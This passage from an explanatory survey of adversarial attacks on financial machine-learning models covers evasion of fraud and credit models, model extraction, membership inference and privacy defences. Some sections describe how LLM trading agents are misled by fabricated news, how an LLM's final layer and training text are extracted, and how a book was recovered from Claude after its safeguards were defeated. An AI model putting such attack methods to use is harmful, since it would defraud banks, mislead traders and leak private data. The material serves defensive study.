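An invented fraud model uses three features on a common scale: the number of past disputes on the account, the amount, and the time since the card's last use, with weights of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. A stolen-card payment has a linear score of 0.9, which the first section's formula converts to a fraud probability of 0.71. The bank refuses any payment above 0.5. A thief who can move each feature by up to 0.5 lowers the first two and raises the third. The linear score falls by 0.5 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 1.25, to −0.35, and the probability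 falls to 0.41, so the payment goes through. Moving each feature by 0.36 would have been enough, since 0.9/2.5 = 0.36.

But the thief cannot change the first feature, the number of disputes on the account. With that feature fixed, the linear score falls by only 0.65 and the probability only to 0.56, so the bank still refuses the payment. To get it approved, he would have to move the other two features by 0.69 each. A lower threshold would also make the attack harder. If the bank refused every payment with a probability above 0.1, even a thief who controlled all three features would have to move each by 1.24, though the bank would then also refuse many more honest customers.

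For nonlinear models, the best direction depends on the input. An attacker who knows the parameters can find it with the same calculus that training uses, adjusting the input to raise the loss instead of the parameters to lower it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives the usual step as x ← Π(x + η · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, η is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the permitted region if it falls outside. In the linear example, a single step of 0.5 gives the probability of 0.41.

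### Why such inputs exist

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013. They found that changes too small for a person to see could make image classifiers give wrong answers, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the field's best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network confidently classified as a gibbon after a tiny change to its pixels.

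Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many small effects. In the linear example, moving three features by 0.01 each lowers the score by just 0.025. But an ordinary image may consist of 150,000 numbers. If each has a weight of only 0.01, moving them all by 0.01 shifts the score by 15, although no single pixel changes visibly.

A later explanation is that models learn patterns that help to predict an image's class but that people do not use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered images slightly so that a network took them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered images far better than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that do help to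 predict the class. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has become a complete theory.

The second one applies fairly well to fraud. If honest customers mostly pay from up-to-date phones, the phone's software version predicts honesty, and the trained model will use it. The pattern is real, but a thief can easily imitate it once he has a reason to.

### Payments are not pictures

The IMF paper's remark about changes that human eyes cannot perceive applies to images, but not to rows of numbers, which have no appearance to preserve. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls an attack on a fraud check imperceptible if it passes the check and no investigator notices it. The change may be large, as long as it is in a field that nobody looks at. The main limit on the attacker is the set A, the rows that somebody can produce.

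Some fields, like the account's past disputes, are fixed, and others depend on each other. Suppose the first feature in the example were the amount divided by the customer's usual spending, instead of past disputes. The thief still could not edit it directly, but it would fall whenever he lowered the amount. If it fell by 0.3, the linear score would drop by another 0.36, to −0.11, and the probability would be 0.47, just low enough to pass. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo et al., 2023) studies card fraud with this problem in mind, because banks compute many features from the few that a customer controls.

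Dependencies between input values can also reveal an attack. If the repayment-to-income ratio in a loan application does not match the income and monthly repayments listed, a simple rule can reject the application before it reaches the model.

A mathematical distance also ignores what a change costs the attacker. Suppose one unit of the amount is $400 and one unit of waiting time is six hours. The thief can reach the threshold by lowering the amount alone by 1.125 units, which costs him $450, or by waiting 1.8 units, about eleven hours, which costs him nothing unless the owner blocks the card in the meantime. Waiting may therefore be cheaper even though it is the larger change. *CaFA* (2025), a method for attacking models that work on tables, searches for changes that follow the data's internal rules and take little effort, on the grounds that real attackers are usually after money.

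### Experiments on credit, fraud and trading models

An attack can appear to succeed but fail once the constraints on valid inputs are taken into account. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, tested a system that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, had built to approve overdrafts. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. Its model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used 46 features, 16 of which a customer could influence. An existing attack on decision trees changed the decision in 75% of cases, but none of the altered requests obeyed the rules of the data, so the true success rate was zero.

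The team then wrote an attack that obeys the rules. It recombines and mutates a population of altered requests and keeps those that come closest to changing the decision, stay near the original, break no rule and are for a large overdraft. The attacker must know which features the model uses, but not the model's parameters. This attack succeeded for 8.45% of the overdrafts and produced about 13,000 valid examples. A customer with one request would probably fail, but a criminal who controls many accounts could pick the vulnerable ones. Success matters because requests that the model approves go through automatically, whereas bank staff review those it rejects.

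Cartella and colleagues at Sony used a public set of 1,000 German loan applications and treated the rejected ones as frauds. Their model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. Three standard attack programs, applied without changes, never succeeded because they were set for a threshold of 0.5 and stopped as soon as the score fell below that. Their failure was therefore not evidence that the model was robust. With the correct threshold, all three succeeded every time, even after the team prohibited impossible values and changes to fields such as age and credit history.

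In one case, it was enough to change only the applicant's checking account, from a small positive balance to "no checking account", which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A real applicant probably couldn't do this, because a lender can check whether somebody has an account with it. The 100% figure depends heavily on which fields the experimenters treat as editable.

For trading models, the attacker may have to control the data feed. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) trained three neural networks to use 25 minutes of share prices to predict whether the price would rise or fall in the next five. The networks were right about two times in three. Since an attacker cannot know tomorrow's prices, the team computed one fixed pattern of small changes in advance, from 120 samples, and added it to later data. The changes averaged 0.02% of the share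 price. On average, they made the networks predict a rise in more than 92% of cases, although prices rose in only half. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

The pattern also worked on data from the following six weeks, though less well during the market turmoil of February 2018. But the attack requires a dishonest broker or someone who can intercept the broker's data. The team suggests comparing prices from several brokers, which costs money and may be too slow for high-frequency traders.

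### Attacks from outside

A black-box attacker can make up for not knowing the parameters in three ways. One is to train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and hope that the same input fools the real model. Attacks can transfer like this because models that learn from similar data tend to rely on similar features. Nehemya and colleagues' attack patterns transferred between their three networks with success rates of about 93% to 95%. All three networks used the same data-preparation code, however, and the team suspects that this explains much of the success.

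Attacking a system that somebody else built is a harder test of transfer. Cartella and colleagues trained a substitute for a commercial fraud check that was in daily use, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to fool the substitute, and submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check. With so few transactions, the underlying acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The experiment also assumed that the attacker had the training data, and the company's confidentiality rules prevented the team from describing the system. Still, evidence from live fraud systems is rare, and a success rate of one in seven might be enough for a thief with many stolen cards.

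An attacker who can see scores, for instance through a partner firm's API, does not need a substitute model. The attacker can send two payments that differ slightly in one feature and compare their scores to find the slope for that feature. Repeating this for every feature gives the direction in which to change the payment.

An attacker can learn a lot from approvals and refusals alone. The first section's toy model, with its threshold of 0.1, refuses payments to foreign merchants above about $651. A thief who knows only that the limit is below $1,000 can find it to within a dollar in ten payments, by trying $500, then $750, and continuing to halve the interval. Attacks such as HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack use a similar search on many features at once. They start from an input that the model already accepts and move it step by step towards the one the attacker wants, making sure the model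 still accepts it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) compares the two attacks on tabular data. HopSkipJump produced about four times as many adversarial examples, but they were further from the originals. Forcing the examples to obey the data's rules added little computing time.

A researcher in a laboratory can query a model almost without limit, but a card thief has to make a real transaction for each query, and a few refusals may get the card blocked. The thief also can't see the card's payment history, from which the bank computes some of its model's features. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) presents an attack on card-fraud detection designed for these limits. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, and has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked.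 Criminals often prefer simpler methods, but this approach fits their situation better than most attacks designed for images.

### False news for trading models

Many trading programs also read text, which outsiders can influence more easily than a price feed. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* reports that models using Twitter posts to forecast share prices made wrong predictions when someone quoted an influencer's tweet with a word or two changed. The attacker needed no access to the investor's model or data.

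In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured what such an attack could cost. They built a trading system that combines a price forecast with a language model's analysis of headlines, and ran it on 14 months of real data. On a single day, the attacker altered headlines in one of two ways invisible to readers. The first replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so the system could not match the headline to a share. The second added a hidden clause about heavy losses. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, misread 99% of the headlines with swapped letters and 67% of those with hidden text.

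The attack reduced the system's cumulative return by about 3.5% on average, and the annual return by 17.7 percentage points in the worst case. The system remained profitable, so its owner might never have noticed. But the attacker has to be able to edit the headlines, as a rogue editor could. A filter that normalises characters and removes invisible text should also stop both tricks.

Such a filter does not help against an ordinary lie. In October 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested an agent that reads market data and news on 15 US shares and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The agent was built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and the attacker could only post text in public. Fabricated market information changed 62% of the agent's decisions, whereas texts that tried to give it orders changed 14%. Two short fabricated reports, one of a chief executive's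 arrest and one of a finance chief who resigned after admitting inflated revenue, changed the decision on every share in every run. In 150 control runs without fabricated news, no decision changed.

Removing the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest report lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%, although this test covered only one share. Adding up to 240 other headlines made no difference, but none of them contradicted the false report.

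Larger models did only somewhat better. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, a model from August 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes a similar test of three models from 2026, with and without an unsourced report of an investigation by the US securities regulator. It argues that a system with several specialised agents has the same weakness as the agent that makes the final trade. Wang and Saxena found that the attack succeeded in 9% of cases when several analyst agents reported to one trader, but in about 75% when the agents debated as equals.

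These success rates measure how often an attack changed a decision, not how much money was lost. In a two-month replay of real prices, a single false report barely changed the account's value. A sustained campaign of false good news left the average victim $1,309 richer on a $10,000 account, because the shares happened to rise. The greater danger is that someone else can choose the trades, particularly if thousands of similar agents read the same post.

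It is also debatable whether the model decides wrongly at all, since a trader who believed the report of the arrest would sell too. A model that tolerates small changes to its inputs is no safer against the false report, because the report is not a slight distortion of a true input. The agent would need a way to check where the report came from.

### Training on attacks, and proving that none exist

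Adversarial training is the most successful general defence. For each training example, the algorithm finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example. Formally, it seeks parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over all permitted changes δ to the input x.

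In the linear example, changing each feature by up to 0.5 can lower a fraud's score by at most 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights and drops signals too weak to justify the added vulnerability. If the training accounts for fields that customers cannot change, only the weights on the other features add to this vulnerability, so the model will rely more on the fixed fields. This is sensible for fraud detection but could be awkward in lending, because the fixed fields in the experiment by Cartella and colleagues included age and sex.

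Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested the defence on 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. They trained five kinds of neural network to recognise loans that borrowers would not repay, then attacked them by combining slope-following with evolutionary search, while keeping within the rules of the data. The percentages below are accuracies, apparently on bad loans only, since a model can hardly be wrong about every loan of both kinds.

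| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the five networks are about equally accurate, and a bank could not tell from those accuracy figures that one of them resists attacks far better than the others. Adversarial training works very well for the first two networks, does little for the third, and makes the last two miss most or all bad loans. It does not seem to make the first two less accurate, but the figures cover only bad loans, so they do not show whether these networks now refuse more good borrowers.

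When Nehemya and colleagues retrained a trading model with 40% adversarial examples, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, so the model remained easy to fool. Its accuracy on clean data also dropped, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since guessing is right half the time, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may find a change that the training missed. Certified robustness means a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the decision. For the linear example the proof is trivial: if no feature moves by 0.36 or more, the bank refuses the payment. For large networks, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proposed classifying many copies of the input with random noise added and taking the majority answer. If the noise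 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 84% of the copies of a payment come out as fraud, then no change with a total length below about 0.5 can alter the majority. (The 84% are themselves an estimate from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.)

The noise makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed model classified 67% of the images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. For 49% of the images, the smoothed model's answer was correct and provably stayed the same under any change of length up to 0.5, which is small for a photograph.

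Such certificates are poorly suited to financial data. Adding random noise makes little sense for a field such as the merchant's country, and a thief does not have to stay within a small distance of his original payment. He can halve the amount if that gets the payment accepted. A certificate also proves only that the decision is stable, so a payment that the model wrongly accepts can still be certified.

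### Why defences that looked strong fell

For years, researchers proposed defences, tested them against existing attacks and reported excellent results that did not last. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven seemed strong because they made the slope of the loss useless to an attacker, but they did not remove the adversarial examples. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was among the defences that did not depend on this effect.

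For example, suppose the bank in the toy fraud model defends it by rounding every feature to a whole number before scoring. A tiny change in the amount then usually has no effect on the score, so the slope is zero and an attack that follows slopes makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding calculates the slope as if there were no rounding. If the amount is 0.9, which rounds to 1, he lowers it by 0.5 to 0.4, which rounds to 0. The linear score falls by 0.8, twice as much as it would have without the defence.

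Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it with adaptive attacks like this one, but later defences have still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke another thirteen published defences in 2020. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For most of the twelve, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

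Simonetto and colleagues conclude that only defences based on adversarial training are reliable and that adaptive attacks have proved all others ineffective. This is slightly overstated, since no attack can break a correct robustness certificate within its limits, but it is a reasonable rule of thumb for the defences a bank is likely to meet.

Studies of financial models do not always test defenses with attacks adapted to them. Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the overdraft model on their adversarial examples, and the attack then failed, but they had repeated it under similar conditions rather than redesigning it for the new model. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests three kinds of credit model against several attacks, but leaves the internal settings of the iterative ones at standard values. This makes the results easy to compare, but may miss an attack tailored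 to the defended model.

Simonetto and colleagues also varied the strength of their attack. On a set of phishing addresses, giving the attack more time made little difference to their best-defended models, but allowing larger changes could greatly reduce their accuracy. A TabNet model defended by adversarial training alone classified about 92% of the attacked addresses correctly at the usual limit on changes, and almost none when that limit was ten times as large.

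## What can an outsider extract from a model in use?

With enough of a model's answers, an outsider may be able to copy the model, find out whether a particular record was in its training data, work out unknown details of such a record, or make a language model repeat passages of its training text. Each of these attacks requires a different method, and a model that resists one may be vulnerable to another.

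### Solving for the parameters

Suppose the bank lets a partner firm query the toy fraud model from the first section and returns exact scores. The firm can calculate the sum behind each score p as s = ln(p/(1 − p)), and three queries are then enough to copy the model.

| Payment | Score p | Sum s |
|---|---|---|
| $500, domestic | 0.0180 | −4.0 |
| $1,000, domestic | 0.0474 | −3.0 |
| $500, foreign | 0.0759 | −2.5 |

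The first two payments differ by $500 and their sums differ by 1, so each dollar adds 0.002. The first and third differ only in the merchant's country, so a foreign merchant adds 1.5. Subtracting the contribution of the $500 from the first sum leaves the starting value of −5.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule. A linear model with d features has d weights and a starting value, and each exact score supplies one linear equation for these d + 1 unknowns. The attacker needs d + 1 queries, as long as each adds new information. (A third domestic payment would not have, since it shows nothing about foreign merchants.) The number of queries doesn't depend on how many payments the bank used to train the model. In the paper's tests on models of this type, a copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have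 cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time.

A decision tree gives the same score to every input that ends at the same leaf, so the attacker has no equations to solve and instead uses the score to recognise the leaf, changing one feature at a time to see where the score changes. On BigML, an online service for training and querying models, the attack copied a tree fitted to German credit data with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. Copying a neural network takes more work. After 11,125 queries, a copy of a small network with 2,225 parameters agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

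Larger networks are even harder to extract. According to NIST, researchers have shown that nobody can recover a network's exact parameters from its answers alone, and that even finding another network with identical behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. But a thief does not need identical behaviour and can instead train a substitute on the network's answers, accepting that it will sometimes be wrong.

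For a bank, the main danger of a copied fraud model is that a thief can practice on it. The thief in the previous section needed about ten real payments to find the limit for foreign merchants. With a copy, he can calculate the $651 limit and send a single payment, so the bank never sees the series of refusals that could have warned it. Even an imperfect copy is useful, because attacks that work on a copy often work on the original.

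A card thief would struggle to copy a fraud-detection model himself, because he has to make a payment for every query. A partner firm with API access, or a customer of a company that sells fraud scores, could do it much more easily.

### Returning less information

The bank could round its scores so that they reveal less about the model. With rounding to two decimals, the three payments above score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and the same calculation puts the limit for foreign merchants at $629 instead of $651. The thief's copy is slightly wrong, but a $629 payment still goes through.

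If the scores are rounded more coarsely, the attacker can still extract the model but needs more queries. With one decimal, he can search for the amount at which the displayed score changes from 0.0 to 0.1, where the exact score is 0.05. Someone who sees only approvals and refusals can still find the limits of $651 for foreign payments and about $1,401 for domestic ones, and can then predict every decision, though not the scores. For more complicated models, Tramèr and colleagues reproduced more than 99% of the decisions from class labels alone, using up to 100 times as many queries as with scores.

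Withholding scores therefore protects a model with thousands of parameters much better than one with three. But it also means that a partner who sees only "refused" cannot tell a borderline payment from an obvious fraud.

### Copying language models

A commercial language model has far too many parameters for this algebra, but an outsider can still extract part of one. The model's last step turns a list of h internal numbers into a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4, for example, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while h is typically in the thousands. Because h is so much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores cannot vary freely. If h were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns, and an attacker could calculate any third list from the first two. An attacker can find h by sending random prompts and counting how many of the resulting lists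 are independent of each other, since that count stops rising at h.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to find h for OpenAI's ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048) models. For under $20, they also recovered the whole last layer of both, up to a linear transformation. The API returned raw scores for only the most likely tokens, but it let users raise any token's score, so the team could push other tokens into the visible list and read their scores. For the larger GPT-3.5, they recovered only h and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

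The last layer is a small part of the model and isn't enough to run a chatbot. Carlini and colleagues present the result mainly as proof that some of a production model's parameters can leak through its API. OpenAI had approved the experiment in advance. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, and both companies then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

An outsider can try to copy a language model's abilities without its parameters by training another model on its answers. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.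 The campaigns mostly targeted coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has an interest in the matter because it supports US limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as a reason for them. It bases its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, but outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. The three accused companies had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

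In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) broadened the accusation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused and Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models to the targets. The accusation no longer comes only from companies, though the three agencies belong to the US government, which is competing with China over AI. China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, because a count of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them.

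If Anthropic's figures are right, a query limit does little to stop a determined copier. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 700 per account, which a busy customer might also send. The company says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. NIST also warns that well-resourced attackers can get round both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Tom's Hardware reports that some copiers do not need to query the model, because they buy logs of other people's conversations with it.

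### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is possible because training lowers the loss on the training records, so a model usually fits them somewhat better than new ones. The simplest test classifies a record as part of the training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold. This works badly because some records are easier to predict than others. A routine grocery payment has a tiny loss whether or not the bank trained the model on it, while an odd payment may have a large loss even if it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that a single threshold cannot reliably distinguish easy records outside the training data from hard records in it.

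Better attacks compare the model with reference models. In an attack that Shokri and colleagues described in 2017, the attacker trains many "shadow models" for the same task. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, he can study how its outputs differ between those records and others. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposed the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which makes this comparison separately for each record.

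Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a bank trained its model on a certain odd payment. He trains 64 reference models with the payment and 64 without it. The payment's loss averages 0.8 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. In the bank's model, the loss is 0.9. If the losses follow bell curves, this loss is nearly 800 times as likely for a model trained on the payment as for one that was not. A test that flagged only losses below a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have missed it. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test based on the loss alone can beat this likelihood ratio, though the guarantee weakens if the losses do not follow bell curves.

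Average accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks. In a pool of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, one attack might flag 60% of the members and 40% of the non-members. It would be right 60% of the time, but it could not expose anyone with confidence, because four in ten of its flags would be wrong. Another attack might flag only 1% of the members and 0.01% of the non-members. Its overall accuracy would be 50.5%, barely better than chance, yet it would expose about 100 members while wrongly flagging only one non-member. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack finds) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. By this measure, most earlier attacks did poorly and LiRA was ten times as powerful.

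A low false-positive rate matters even more when members are rare. If only 100 people in a pool of 10,000 were members, the second attack would correctly flag one member and wrongly flag about one outsider, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

### What strong attacks achieve against language models

Reference models are so expensive to train that researchers long tested only weak attacks on large language models, or strong attacks on tiny ones. In controlled tests, some weak attacks that had seemed to do well were often barely better than guessing. The earlier tests had compared text from before a model's training cutoff with newer text, which an attack can tell apart by date.

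In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test LiRA at a larger scale. They measured success mainly by the AUC, the probability that a random example from the training data gets a higher score than a random example from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 128 reference models and one pass through the training data, the highest AUC at any size was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model reached 0.553.

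Training on the same data repeatedly made the models more vulnerable. In one experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. A bank that adapts a language model to its customers' letters may well train on a small dataset several times, so results from a single pass through millions of web documents could understate its risk.

An attacker is unlikely to have 128 reference models, or training data that resemble the bank's closely enough to build them. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use fewer resources could achieve under the same conditions. The attack's accuracy also varies widely across records, which their averages don't show. Half of the records in their pool were members, but among the 1,000 that LiRA scored highest, 713 were. An attacker who labelled all 1,000 as members would do clearly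 better than guessing but would still be wrong about 287 of them.

How much an attacker learns by correctly guessing that a person's record was in the training data depends on what the records have in common. He must already have the record to make the guess, so if a bank trained its model on all its customers, he learns only that the person is a customer. He learns more from a debt-collection model trained on borrowers who had fallen behind on payments, because he then knows that the person had fallen behind.

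### Missing details and reconstructed records

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and wants the rest. He might know a borrower's age, address and income, but not whether she defaulted. He fills in each possible answer, queries the model, and keeps the one that fits best. But a good credit model also predicts default fairly well for people outside its training data. If the attacker is right 80% of the time about borrowers in the data and 79% about everyone else, he has mostly learned how default relates to income, and very little about these particular borrowers. Reporting only the first figure exaggerates the leak.

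In model inversion, an attacker searches for the input to which the model gives the highest score for a chosen class. Fredrikson and colleagues used this method in 2015 to produce recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. Each class in such a model is one person, so a typical input for the class resembles that person. A fraud model has only two classes, and the toy model gives its highest score to an infinitely large payment to a foreign merchant, which matches no real payment. According to NIST, inversion recovers typical representatives of a class but cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

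Copying the model first can reduce the number of queries needed for inversion. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in a face-recognition model would take about 800,000 queries. They copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces equally well from the copy.

An attacker usually needs more than queries to reconstruct a training record. NIST describes one method that starts from knowledge of every other training record and another that starts from a network's parameters. A few types of model are easier targets because they store training examples in their parameters. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable handwritten digits from one such model. In property inference, the attacker seeks facts about the dataset as a whole. An attacker might estimate what share of a lender's borrowers had defaulted, which would identify no one but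 could interest a competitor.

Boukherouaa and colleagues warned in 2021 that attackers could acquire training data containing sensitive financial and personal information. These experiments give little reason to expect attackers to steal whole records from an ordinary credit or fraud model that they can only query, but that conclusion does not extend to language models.

### Text that comes out word for word

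A language model may memorize a passage that occurs many times in its training text and reproduce the rest when given the opening words. An attacker can supply an opening and collect continuations, or generate large amounts of text and use a membership test to pick out passages likely copied from the training text.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between token probabilities compound. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it produces the passage 61% of the time. At 0.8 per token, the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000. An attacker would then need about 160,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once, and would also need a way to recognise it.

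In 2021 Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 passages from GPT-2 that they suspected were copied from its training text. They confirmed that 604 were, some of which contained people's names and contact details. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually produced other text, and for about $200 they collected more than 10,000 passages that matched text from the web. In 2025 Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available model from Meta, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to continue it correctly for 50 tokens at least half the time.

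Commercial models have filters meant to prevent this. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported tests of four such models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered about 96% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after defeating its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Both models dated from 2025, and the results differ too much to support a general figure for commercial models.

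A famous book is widely copied and quoted online, while a customer's letter may appear in the training data only once. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the passages that LiRA had correctly identified as members after a single training pass. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how easy a passage was to identify as a member and how easy it was to extract. A bank that tests its model for only one of these leaks could therefore miss the other.

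The simplest precaution is to remove duplicate text from the training data. In a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, this made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. A bank can also delete account numbers from the letters it uses to train a model. Neither step protects records that an assistant can look up while it runs, because someone who manipulates the assistant can obtain them even if the model hasn't memorised them.

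### Differential privacy

Suppose ten customers have an average balance of $5,000, and the average rises to $5,500 when an eleventh joins. Anyone who sees both averages can calculate that the new customer has $10,500. Adding random noise to each average helps hide that balance, and differential privacy provides a way to measure how well it is hidden.

A training algorithm M satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

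P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Let D contain a certain customer's record and D′ lack it, and let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to call the customer a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. So, for any attack whatsoever,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

If δ is negligible, ε = 1 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, an attack can find at most 0.27% of the members. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit at that false-positive rate. It does set one at lower rates, such as 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. NIST notes that the 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61. At that value, the formula limits only attacks with a false-positive rate below about one in 330 million.

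An attack may still fail when the privacy guarantee is weak, because the guarantee bounds the worst case and real attackers usually do much less well. NIST recommends that developers also measure leakage directly, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and then trying to detect them in the finished model.

The most common method of private training, DP-SGD, limits how far any single record can move the parameters at each step and then adds random noise. Like robust training, it lowers accuracy, because it also weakens rare but genuine patterns. In 2022 De and colleagues trained a private image classifier from scratch at ε = 8 and reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Comparable networks without privacy reach about 95%. The loss was much smaller when they started from a network already trained on other images. On ImageNet, they came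 within 4.3 percentage points of the best non-private result at the time.

Differential privacy still greatly reduces the performance of language models. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each training sequence. By Google's own comparison, it performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

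A bank also has to decide whether one record means one payment or one customer. If a customer has made 100 payments, a guarantee of ε = 1 per payment may weaken to ε = 100 for the customer. Retraining weakens the guarantee too. If the bank trains a new model on the same payments every month, each time with ε = 1, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 12 after a year, though tighter methods give less. Differential privacy also does not stop someone from copying the model, because it protects only the training data.

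### Is a model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention model inversion, and Boukherouaa and colleagues remarked that privacy laws of this kind were not designed to deal with it. But the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and in 2018 Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that a model vulnerable to inversion might itself be personal data.

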